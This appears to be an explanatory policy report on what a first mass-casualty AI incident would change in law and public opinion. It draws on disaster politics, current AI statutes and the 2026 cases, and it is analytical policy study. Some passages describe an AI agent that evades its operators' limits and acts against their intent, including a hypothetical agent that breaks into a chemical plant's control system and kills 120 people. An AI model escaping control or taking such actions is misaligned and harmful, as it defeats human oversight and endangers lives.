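# What a first mass-casualty AI incident would change in policy and public opinion

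## What counts as a mass-casualty AI incident, and why might one change policy?

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to adopt serious rules for AI only after an AI-related disaster has killed a large number of people. A mass-casualty AI incident is one in which an AI system's action, failure or use contributes materially to many deaths, and forecasters often set the threshold at 100. Some people doubt that such an incident would lead to good rules, and expect a response that is panicked, misdirected or almost nonexistent. Both views are about the political response, and neither requires a view on how likely the incident is.

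Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, judges that breaking the deadlock on global AI governance will probably take a significant disruption, though it adds that a crisis guarantees neither progress nor good practice. The Substack writer gabsherm observes in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that the US Congress often passes sweeping bipartisan laws quickly after a crisis. In The Progressive in April 2026, a university student who had interviewed AI safety researchers called for legislation to be prepared in advance and held until the political moment arrives. Researchers also fear such a crisis. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, said in June 2026 that almost everyone in AI can agree that the field "doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". He did not elaborate, but Landymore (2026), the journalist who reported the remark in *Top AI Researchers Terrified of a "Chernobyl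 Moment"*, took it to mean that a disaster could permanently turn the public against AI.

California and New York both passed laws on the most advanced AI models without waiting for a mass-casualty incident, so the expectation that regulation would need one is wrong if taken literally. But those laws mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report accidents, and neither gives an official the power to stop a dangerous model. Rules that strong may still need a disaster first.

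### Three ways AI could contribute to many deaths

The definition covers events that have little in common except the deaths. In an AI-assisted attack, for example, a small group might make a nerve agent with a chatbot's help and release it in a subway. The attackers would clearly have killed the passengers, but it would be much harder to establish what the model added. Investigators would need the chat logs, and would then have to judge whether the group could have succeeded with textbooks and a search engine. If the group ran a downloadable model on its own computers, no company would have any logs.

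A failure of an AI-run system is different because engineers can usually reconstruct what happened, so the argument is about how to divide the blame. If software that dispatches ambulances across a large city broke down during a heat wave, people might blame the model's error, the bad data it was given, or the manager who removed the human dispatcher. Some would say AI caused the disaster and others would say cost-cutting did, and both may be right.

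The hardest case to establish is probably one in which an agent (an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own) acts against its operators' intent, gets around the limits they set, and causes deaths. Investigators must rule out more ordinary explanations, such as an ambiguous instruction, a bug or an intruder who steered the agent. The developer holds most of the evidence and has a large stake in what they conclude.

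Attribution, the judgement of what or who caused an event, can come well after the event. Chatham House recounts how the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Reporters could show the diverted ambulances but had little information on the source, and the formal attribution to a group linked to North Korea came only later. An attack by an AI agent would also raise the question of whether a person or the model chose the target. The delay matters because, according to Chatham House, contested origins are one feature of the crises that produce the least governance.

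The phrase "warning shot" is common in discussions of AI risk, but writers use it to mean different things. Some reserve it for near misses, reasoning that a shot that hits someone is no longer a warning. Others use it for a real disaster, on the scale of a successful terrorist attack, that warns of something worse to come. This section uses a broader sense, which is more useful here, of an alarming or harmful event, short of the worst, that people take as evidence of a larger danger. A mass-casualty incident need not be a warning shot in this sense. If hackers used an AI agent to kill hundreds of people, the public might well draw a lesson about hackers rather than about AI.

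### How a disaster turns into a law

The standard account of why a disaster sometimes changes policy comes from the political scientist John Kingdon. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people in and around the US federal government, describes three streams that run largely independently of one another.

The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials and the public have come to think someone should fix. Statistics or a disaster can move a condition into this stream. The stream of proposals (Kingdon called it the policy stream) consists of ideas that specialists draft, criticize and revise, often for years before anyone in power is interested. An idea tends to survive if it looks workable, fits the values of the people who would have to adopt it, and can overcome foreseeable obstacles such as cost. The politics stream consists of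 the national mood, pressure from organized interests, and changes of government.

Major change becomes possible when the three streams meet. Kingdon called that short period a policy window, and he called people who have a proposal ready and push it through policy entrepreneurs. The window can close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they fail and give up, when key people leave office, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready.

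A deadly AI incident would affect these streams unevenly. It would immediately push AI up the list of problems and might shift the national mood, but it would not produce a bill. People who expect a crisis therefore put great weight on proposals drafted beforehand. As gabsherm recounts, Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within days, on terms built largely around a three-page proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier. The 2022 law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks followed the 2020 SolarWinds hack, and it drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public. These are hand-picked successes, and in both the winning text came from inside government, as gabsherm concedes, so they are less encouraging for outside advocates than they may seem.

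Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and concentrates that harm in a place or a community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at practically the same time, which matters because officials and industry get no head start in managing the news. In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that an event's effect depended heavily on who was organized to use it. Oil spills mobilized environmental groups that already had demands, but no comparable public lobby existed for hurricane policy.

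Some AI harms would fail Birkland's test no matter how many people they killed. If a diagnostic tool used in 300 hospitals missed a few more heart attacks than the doctors it replaced, 120 people might die over a year without any single event for the public to see. Statisticians would find those deaths long afterward, if at all.

Attention to even a true focusing event rises steeply and then fades, and Birkland's later work on disasters treats the lessons officials draw from them as perishable too. Chatham House lists the ways a window for policy change closes: attention moves on, the usual political constraints return, interest groups go back to defending their positions, or another crisis arrives. A slow investigation could use up much of the time available. If experts needed a year to establish that an AI agent had acted against its operators' intent, legislators might have turned to other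 issues by the time they received the finding.

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how strong the reaction will be. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the classic explanation in "Perception of Risk" (*Science*, 1987). It drew on surveys in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics, most of which could be reduced to two factors. The first was dread, which was higher for hazards that felt uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfairly distributed. The second was how unknown a hazard seemed, which was higher for hazards that seemed new, unobservable and slow to show their harm. Experts' judgements of risk tracked yearly deaths fairly closely, but the public's did not. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth.

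Slovic derived from this the idea of signal value, the extent to which people read an accident as a sign of worse to come, apart from the harm it did. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because everyone believes they understand trains. A small accident in a poorly understood technology can have enormous consequences if people take it as a warning. Slovic's main example was the reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody directly.

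The argument suggests that the three kinds of AI incident would not have the same effect even if they killed the same number of people. An agent that escaped its operators' control would score high on both dread and the unknown. A crashed dispatch system looks more like the train wreck. The subway attack could have a large or small effect, depending on whether people saw it as a story about terrorists or about what anyone can now learn from a chatbot. This is an extrapolation, since Slovic's surveys predate the technology by decades. Daily use may also have made AI feel familiar, but people can be familiar with a chatbot and still believe that nobody really understands how it works, and the score for the unknown depends largely on that belief.

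### What the law already requires

California law already sets numerical thresholds for catastrophic AI risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

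The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The law excludes information that was already publicly accessible in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

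A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, as well as loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act now uses nearly the same definitions. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 referred to 100 or more deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), but the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) changed that to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. New York is much stricter on time. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. California's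 reporting period starts at discovery, which gives a company more leeway while attribution is in doubt. The New York law is not yet in force; Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed an effective date of January 1, 2027 when the site checked the code in November.

The European Union's AI Act has no mass-casualty threshold. Under the 2024 text, a malfunction that leads to even one death is a "serious incident". Article 73 generally gives the provider of a high-risk AI system 15 days to report a serious incident, but only 10 if someone dies and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for one large group and to 2028 for others, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A provider could therefore argue that it owes no Article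 73 report until the rules apply to its system.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The same package of amendments gave the office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
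|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | In stages; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | One death |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days for high-risk systems, 10 after a death |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Maximum fine for failing to report | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Depends on the provider and the duty |

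In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, the bill would let the government block a model's release if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. Headlines soon misreported this as a requirement that 50 people die before the government could halt a model.

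According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before a model could be suspended. No other agency could suspend a model. Walker (2026), in *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, objects that the labs might pay the evaluators, a fair worry about any such scheme. Anthropic says the bill reflects its policy framework of June 2026. That framework (Anthropic, 2026) presented court enforcement as one of several possible safeguards against an overreaching regulator, and also listed restrictions on models already in use as a remedy for extreme cases.

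### An incident with 120 deaths

Suppose that on Monday, December 14, 2026, a large American developer discovers that an unsupervised agent running on its newest frontier model has broken into the control system of a chemical plant in California, causing a gas release that killed 120 people. The death toll exceeds the threshold of 50, and an unsupervised cyberattack is on California's list.

If the agent is still active, or other plants are in danger, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours, which means by Tuesday. Its report to the Office of Emergency Services is due by December 29. That report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the model was in internal use. It is exempt from public records requests, so the public would have to learn of the model's role some other way. New York would receive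 no report, because its law has not yet taken effect. If the developer had made the same discovery on Monday, January 4, 2027, and the model had been operating in New York, a report would be due there by that Thursday. If the plant had been in Rotterdam, the developer would have to report to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. If it had also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it would have to do so within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement.

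The state reporting duties might not apply if the deaths had a different cause. If the 120 had died because the ambulance software failed, the developer might not have to report it to California. The software may not run on a frontier model, and a blameless malfunction does not resemble any of the listed crimes, which do not include manslaughter. Lawyers could still argue that the failure was a "loss of control", which the statute does not define. An attack that used a model's advice on conventional explosives would probably not have to be reported either, since the law lists only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

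SB 53 gives no California official the power to order a shutdown. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but the violation would be a late report or a broken safety plan. Liability for the deaths would fall under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in shutdown mechanisms, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's closest equivalent to a shutdown power is Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, which bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A developer with an up-to-date filing meets that requirement whatever its model has done.

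Governments have some power to act after a company reports a catastrophe, though the student in The Progressive concluded that they had none. On June 12, 2026, two months after that article, the Trump administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to one of its models. According to the legal research group LawAI, this amounted in practice to an order to withdraw the model from the public. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) also describes the controls as forcing the withdrawal. But Congress designed export controls to keep technology from foreigners, so they would fit badly if the danger came from an American customer. The European Commission has a more direct power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that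 refuses. None of these powers would retrieve copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

Anthropic's draft would let the Commerce Department go to court in the chemical plant case, but the 120 deaths would only be evidence. The judge would have to find that the model still posed an imminent risk to more than 50 people, and a developer that had patched the fault over the weekend would argue that it no longer did.

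## What did Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, 9/11 and COVID-19 change?

People who try to predict the response to a deadly AI incident usually look to a few famous disasters, with death tolls ranging from zero to about 15 million. The attacks of September 11, 2001 led to a sweeping law in 45 days. COVID-19 killed thousands of times as many people, but governments took more than five years to adopt a treaty, which is still not in force.

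| | Deaths | Leading response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | None directly | An industry safety body | 9 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | About 30 within months, perhaps thousands eventually | Two international conventions | 5 months |
| 9/11, September 2001 | 2,977 | USA Patriot Act | 45 days |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | About 15 million by the end of 2021 | WHO Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years |

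### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments, and part of the reactor core melted. The reactor building held in most of the radiation. According to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the 2 million people nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, with no detectable effect on health. Even so, about 140,000 people left their homes.

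Two weeks after the accident, President Jimmy Carter set up a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) reported on October 30 and blamed training, management and complacency more than equipment. J. Samuel Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004) recounts that a very similar sequence of events had begun at an Ohio plant in 1977, but an operator there closed a backup valve in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had taken effective action to warn other plants.

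The Three Mile Island commission fell just short of a majority for recommending a moratorium on new construction permits. It did recommend replacing the NRC's commissioners with a single administrator. Carter's advisers opposed that, partly because no key member of Congress supported it, and the NRC kept its structure but gained a stronger chairman.

The NRC had stopped issuing licenses while it worked out what to fix. In his *Remarks Announcing Actions in Response to the Commission's Report* (1979), Carter endorsed the pause but urged the agency to end it within six months, because he thought the country was too dependent on foreign oil to give up nuclear power. In April 1980 the NRC allowed North Anna 2, a new reactor in Virginia, to load fuel and run at low power. That August it approved a full operating license for the reactor and made an adequate emergency plan a condition of any new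 operating license.

The industry's own response may have been more effective. Utility executives saw that an accident at one plant could ruin all of them, and hoped to keep the government out of plant management. In January 1980 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a budget of $11 million. It inspects and rates plants, and relies heavily on embarrassing the executives whose plants do badly. When it emerged in 1987 that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty, the NRC closed the plant for two years and INPO got the owner's board to replace its top managers. By Samuel Walker's account, automatic shutdowns, safety-system failures and workers' radiation doses all fell across the industry after the mid-1980s. INPO still exists, and the NRC still stations resident inspectors at every plant.

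Americans' support for building more nuclear plants fell sharply after Three Mile Island, then partly recovered. In Harris polls, supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point just after it, according to Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*. The lead grew back to 19 points by August 1979, disappeared for a while when the Kemeny report came out, and stood at 12 in January 1980. Yet the share of people who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only 2 points between October 1978 and the week after the accident.

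IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, citing sociologist Eugene Rosa's analysis of 26 years of polls, reports that opinion on nuclear power was about evenly split after the Three Mile Island accident and that opposition grew strongly only in the early 1980s. In surveys of local residents, approval of the government's handling of the accident fell from 69% in April 1979 to 32% the following March.

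### Did the accident end the growth of nuclear power?

The American nuclear industry seems to have been in decline before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe killed it. US utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, calculate that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

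*Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011), an earlier and longer version of their argument, adds that utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The oil shocks cut growth in electricity demand from about 7% a year to around 3%. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, and by the late 1970s they had at least 30% more. Interest rates then reached about 20%, which is ruinous for a project that takes a decade to build.

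Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, argue the opposite. They point out that utilities abandoned 32 partly built reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with only three before the accident. They also built a "synthetic" United States, a weighted mix of other countries that tracks American reactor construction before 1979, and compared it with actual US construction afterward. They conclude that without the accident the US might have about 200 more reactors today.

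That estimate is hard to believe because it assumes the US would have kept pace with countries whose utilities were still ordering reactors, when American utilities had nearly stopped. The point about half-built plants is stronger, since the new safety rules raised their costs partway through construction. The accident probably contributed to the cancellation of some of those plants and made new orders politically harder, but the boom in orders had already ended.

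### Chernobyl

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986, killed two workers that night, and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected countries, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed. Estimates that include small doses across Europe are several times higher.

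The Soviet government said nothing at first about the Chernobyl explosion. Workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the fallout on April 28, and Moscow admitted the accident only after Swedish officials asked about it. At the time, no treaty required a country to warn its neighbors. Five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires governments to give early notice of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can ask for and provide help.

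Negotiators could move that fast partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident. Experts turned these into draft treaties in under four weeks that summer. The Soviet Union was also already a member of the agency, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference called by its Cold War rivals.

Harm that crossed borders also mattered. Three Mile Island hurt no other country, and governments treated it as an American problem to learn from. It led to more IAEA safety reviews but no treaty. The 2011 meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima plant, which followed a tsunami, received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but governments agreed only on a nonbinding action plan. They already had conventions on notification and assistance by then, so the gap in international rules was less obvious.

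Groundwork also preceded the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. The UN's environment program had spent years preparing a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont came to see a profit in substitutes for the gases responsible. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. These cases suggest that an alarming event is most likely to lead to a treaty if its cause is clear, several countries are at risk, a trusted institution can bring them together, a remedy is available, and the major governments have reasons to agree. The cases are too few, and the conditions overlap too much, to tell which of the five are essential.

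The conventions of 1986 dealt with what happens after an accident. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how countries run their plants, until 1994, and it came into force in 1996. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and western Europeans were worried about the aging reactors it had left behind. The convention requires governments to report on their plants and answer questions from other members, but it has no penalties.

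Countries reacted very differently to Chernobyl. Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. West Germany's Social Democrats committed to a phase-out within months of the accident, but they were in opposition. They did not pass a phase-out law until 2002, and Germany's last reactors closed in 2023, after Fukushima had hardened opinion again. France kept its reactors and continued to build more. The amount of fallout does not explain these differences well. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had an ally in parliament, the Greens, with no comparable counterpart in France. This fits Birkland's finding that a focusing event matters most when organized groups can use it.

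Chernobyl also affected opinion in the United States, where it did no measurable harm. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, which draws on the Roper Center's archive of polls, reports that after the accident 62% of Americans opposed building more plants. In 1976, according to the same archive, 31% were against and 48% in favor. Opposition was still at 60% in March 1999, according to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, but has since faded. In Bisconti Research's survey *Public opinion 2026*, 77% of Americans favored nuclear energy, though that question is broader than one about building new plants, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

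### The attacks of September 11, 2001

Congress authorized the use of military force three days after the 9/11 attacks. The House passed the Patriot Act on October 24 by 357 votes to 66, the Senate passed it the next day by 98 to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on October 26.

The Patriot Act ran to hundreds of pages, and few members of Congress had probably read them all. It let investigators follow a suspect from phone to phone with a single wiretap order, search a home and tell the owner later, and demand business records through a secret court. It also tightened the rules on money laundering and made it easier to detain immigrants. Officials had proposed much of this before the September 11 attacks, which gave them an opportunity to pass it. The Justice Department had asked for some of the same powers after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and Congress had refused.

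Public support for trading civil liberties for security rose after 9/11 and then fell, but most of the legal changes stayed. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, 29% said yes in 1997, 55% in the days after the attacks and 40% by 2011. Congress had set the Patriot Act's most contentious powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made nearly all of them permanent. It ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. The act's broad version of the power to demand business records lapsed in 2020. The Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration, both created in the same period, still exist.

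The US response to 9/11 also spread to Iraq, which had nothing to do with the attacks. Investigators correctly identified the hijackers and al-Qaeda within days, but in a Washington Post poll of August 2003, five months after the US invaded Iraq, 69% of Americans still thought it at least somewhat likely that Saddam Hussein had been personally involved.

"Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire" (*Risk Analysis*, 2006), by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, found that Americans flew less and drove more for about a year after 9/11, and that fatal crashes exceeded the baseline from earlier years in every month of that period. It estimated that about 1,500 people died on the road because fear led them to avoid planes, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked flights. The cause is disputed. "Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)" (Su and colleagues, 2009)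 found that the rise in deaths was concentrated in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and argued that stressed people were driving badly.

### COVID-19

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the COVID-19 pandemic caused 14.9 million more deaths in 2020 and 2021 than would otherwise have occurred. That is far more than the earlier disasters caused, but the rules that followed were not proportionally more extensive. Governments spent enormous sums on the emergency, and vaccines arrived at record speed. Governments have done much less to prevent the next pandemic.

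Nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. US intelligence agencies disagreed about whether the virus came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. The two explanations call for different remedies. If the virus leaked from a laboratory, the obvious step is to restrict experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. If it came from an animal market, the priority should be the wildlife trade, and some gain-of-function research might help predict the next outbreak.

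American rules on such research have been unstable as a result. In May 2024 the White House published a stricter policy on risky pathogen experiments, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before it was to begin, President Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to replace the policy.

The pandemic left public-health officials in many US states with less power. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws limiting public-health powers by September 2021. In at least 16 of them, legislators had restricted officials' power to order masks, quarantine or isolation. Supporters of these laws were reacting to the emergency measures themselves, and thought that unelected officials had closed schools and churches for too long.

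Confidence in experts fell too. In January 2019, 86% of Americans told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest. The share was 87% in April 2020, early in the pandemic, and 73% by October 2023. It fell most among Republicans.

The main international result of COVID-19 is the WHO Pandemic Agreement. Governments agreed to negotiate it in December 2021, and the World Health Assembly adopted it on May 20, 2025. It commits countries to better prevention and surveillance, and to fairer access to vaccines and drugs. The hardest question was how countries that share samples of a dangerous pathogen will benefit from the products companies make using those samples. The Assembly left that to an annex, which it hoped to adopt in May 2026. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the annex is adopted, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries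 ratify it. The WHO has no power to enforce it. The United States withdrew from the negotiations and then from the WHO, and is not taking part.

Governments got further with a less publicized reform, because amending a treaty that nearly every country had joined was easier than starting a new one. In 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, which cover the reporting of outbreaks. The changes took effect in September 2025 for most countries, though the US rejected them.

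### Disasters that nobody remembers

Histories of famous disasters are biased, because a disaster that changed nothing is less likely to become famous. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, avoided this bias by comparing 85 countries. Under a UN framework, governments had graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early-warning systems and preparedness. The researchers tested whether grades rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where floods, storms, earthquakes and other hazards had been unusually frequent or severe in the first period. They judged what was unusual for each country using records of 10,976 events since 1970.

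Most countries (63) reported some improvement, but the link between disasters and improvement was very weak and slightly negative. The link changed little with the measure used (deaths, people affected, economic losses or the number of events) or with how rich the country was. Chile and Japan both suffered economic losses far above their long-term averages, but Chile's average grade rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain of any country, while Japan's did not change.

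Self-assigned grades are a crude measure. Japan shut down its reactors and created a new nuclear regulator after the 2011 tsunami, but the grades reflected neither change. The study also tests whether worse disasters bring more reform on average, so it doesn't rule out a rare event that transforms policy. It is still strong evidence against assuming that a high death toll is enough to bring reform.

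Mass shootings in the United States offer a better test of cause and effect, because they happen often and, after adjusting for population, more or less at random. In "The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy" (*Journal of Public Economics*, 2020), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin used more than 20,000 state gun bills from a 25-year period to compare states that had just had a mass shooting with states that had not. A single mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in that state the following year. Per death, mass shootings had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as ordinary gun homicides.

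In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions doubled in the year after a mass shooting. In states with Democratic-controlled legislatures, the researchers found no significant effect on enacted laws. Legislators in both parties had settled views about guns long before any given shooting, and many Republicans believe that armed citizens would stop the next one.

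Yousaf (2021), in *Sticking to One's Guns*, found that mass shootings reduced the Republican vote share by 1.7 percentage points in the counties where they took place, and got similar results by comparing successful attacks with failed ones. A drop that small in one county would rarely change who controls a state legislature.

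## What have AI incidents changed so far in law and public opinion?

The events of 2026 suggest that the number of deaths does not reliably predict how governments respond to AI. The deadliest event led mainly to questions that the Pentagon has not publicly answered. The US government imposed perhaps its toughest restriction on an AI company when nobody had died.

| | Deaths | Leading response |
|---|---|---|
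| Minab school strike, February | About 150 to 175 | Questions from Congress |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting, February | 8 victims | Debate over reporting dangerous users to police |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June | None | Temporary withdrawal of two models |
| OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, July | None | Bills in Congress and a voluntary accord |

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other totals range from 150 to 175. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) counts at least 123 children among the dead, while Newsweek puts the number at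 about 120. All the death tolls exceed 100, the usual threshold for a mass-casualty incident, so if AI contributed materially to the strike, the first mass-casualty AI incident has already happened.

The US military was using Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir to sift intelligence and suggest targets. Newsweek reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Careful checking at that pace would take a very large staff. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Erfan, a partisan Substack writer, overstated the officials' account in a headline claiming that the Pentagon blamed AI.

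Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if so, a person who approves a target without checking it adds little protection. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

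More than 160 members of Congress sent the Pentagon questions about the strike, and some lawmakers proposed bills to keep humans in control of weapons. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) describes senators' efforts to restrict the military's use of AI but argues that important gaps in the protection of civilians remain. The deaths in Minab did not stop the Pentagon from adopting Maven as a permanent program in March, within weeks of the strike, though officials had presumably been preparing that decision for some time.

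The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. Later, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by late November. On November 2, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask defense officials about AI and targeting.

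Minab is a weak test of what would happen after a disaster in an American city. The victims were foreigners in a war, with no representatives in Congress, and the government that fired the missiles also controls the evidence. Still, it is strong evidence that 100 deaths and a plausible link to AI are not enough to bring new rules.

### The shooting in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Its staff discussed alerting the police, but the company decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the police only after the shooting.

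The Canadian debate therefore centered on whether AI companies must report dangerous users. Federal privacy law allows but does not require a company to disclose personal information in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives, and the company said it would loosen its criteria for contacting the police.

A legal duty to report would reduce the company's discretion, but it could also produce many false alarms. A company with a billion users that reported one in every 10,000 would send police 100,000 names, nearly all belonging to people who would never hurt anyone. Some users might also stop confiding violent thoughts to a chatbot that could have steered them toward help.

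After the shooting, people saw a violent person and a company that had kept quiet, so they asked for reporting rules. Few would take the shooting as a sign that AI systems were escaping human control, and it did little to help people who wanted limits on the most powerful models.

### A restriction that needed no deaths

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic followed a demonstration of what might go wrong. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) trace the change in the Trump administration's attitude to April, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. Mythos alarmed national security officials and financial regulators. In early June, President Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. The order explicitly did not authorize compulsory licensing.

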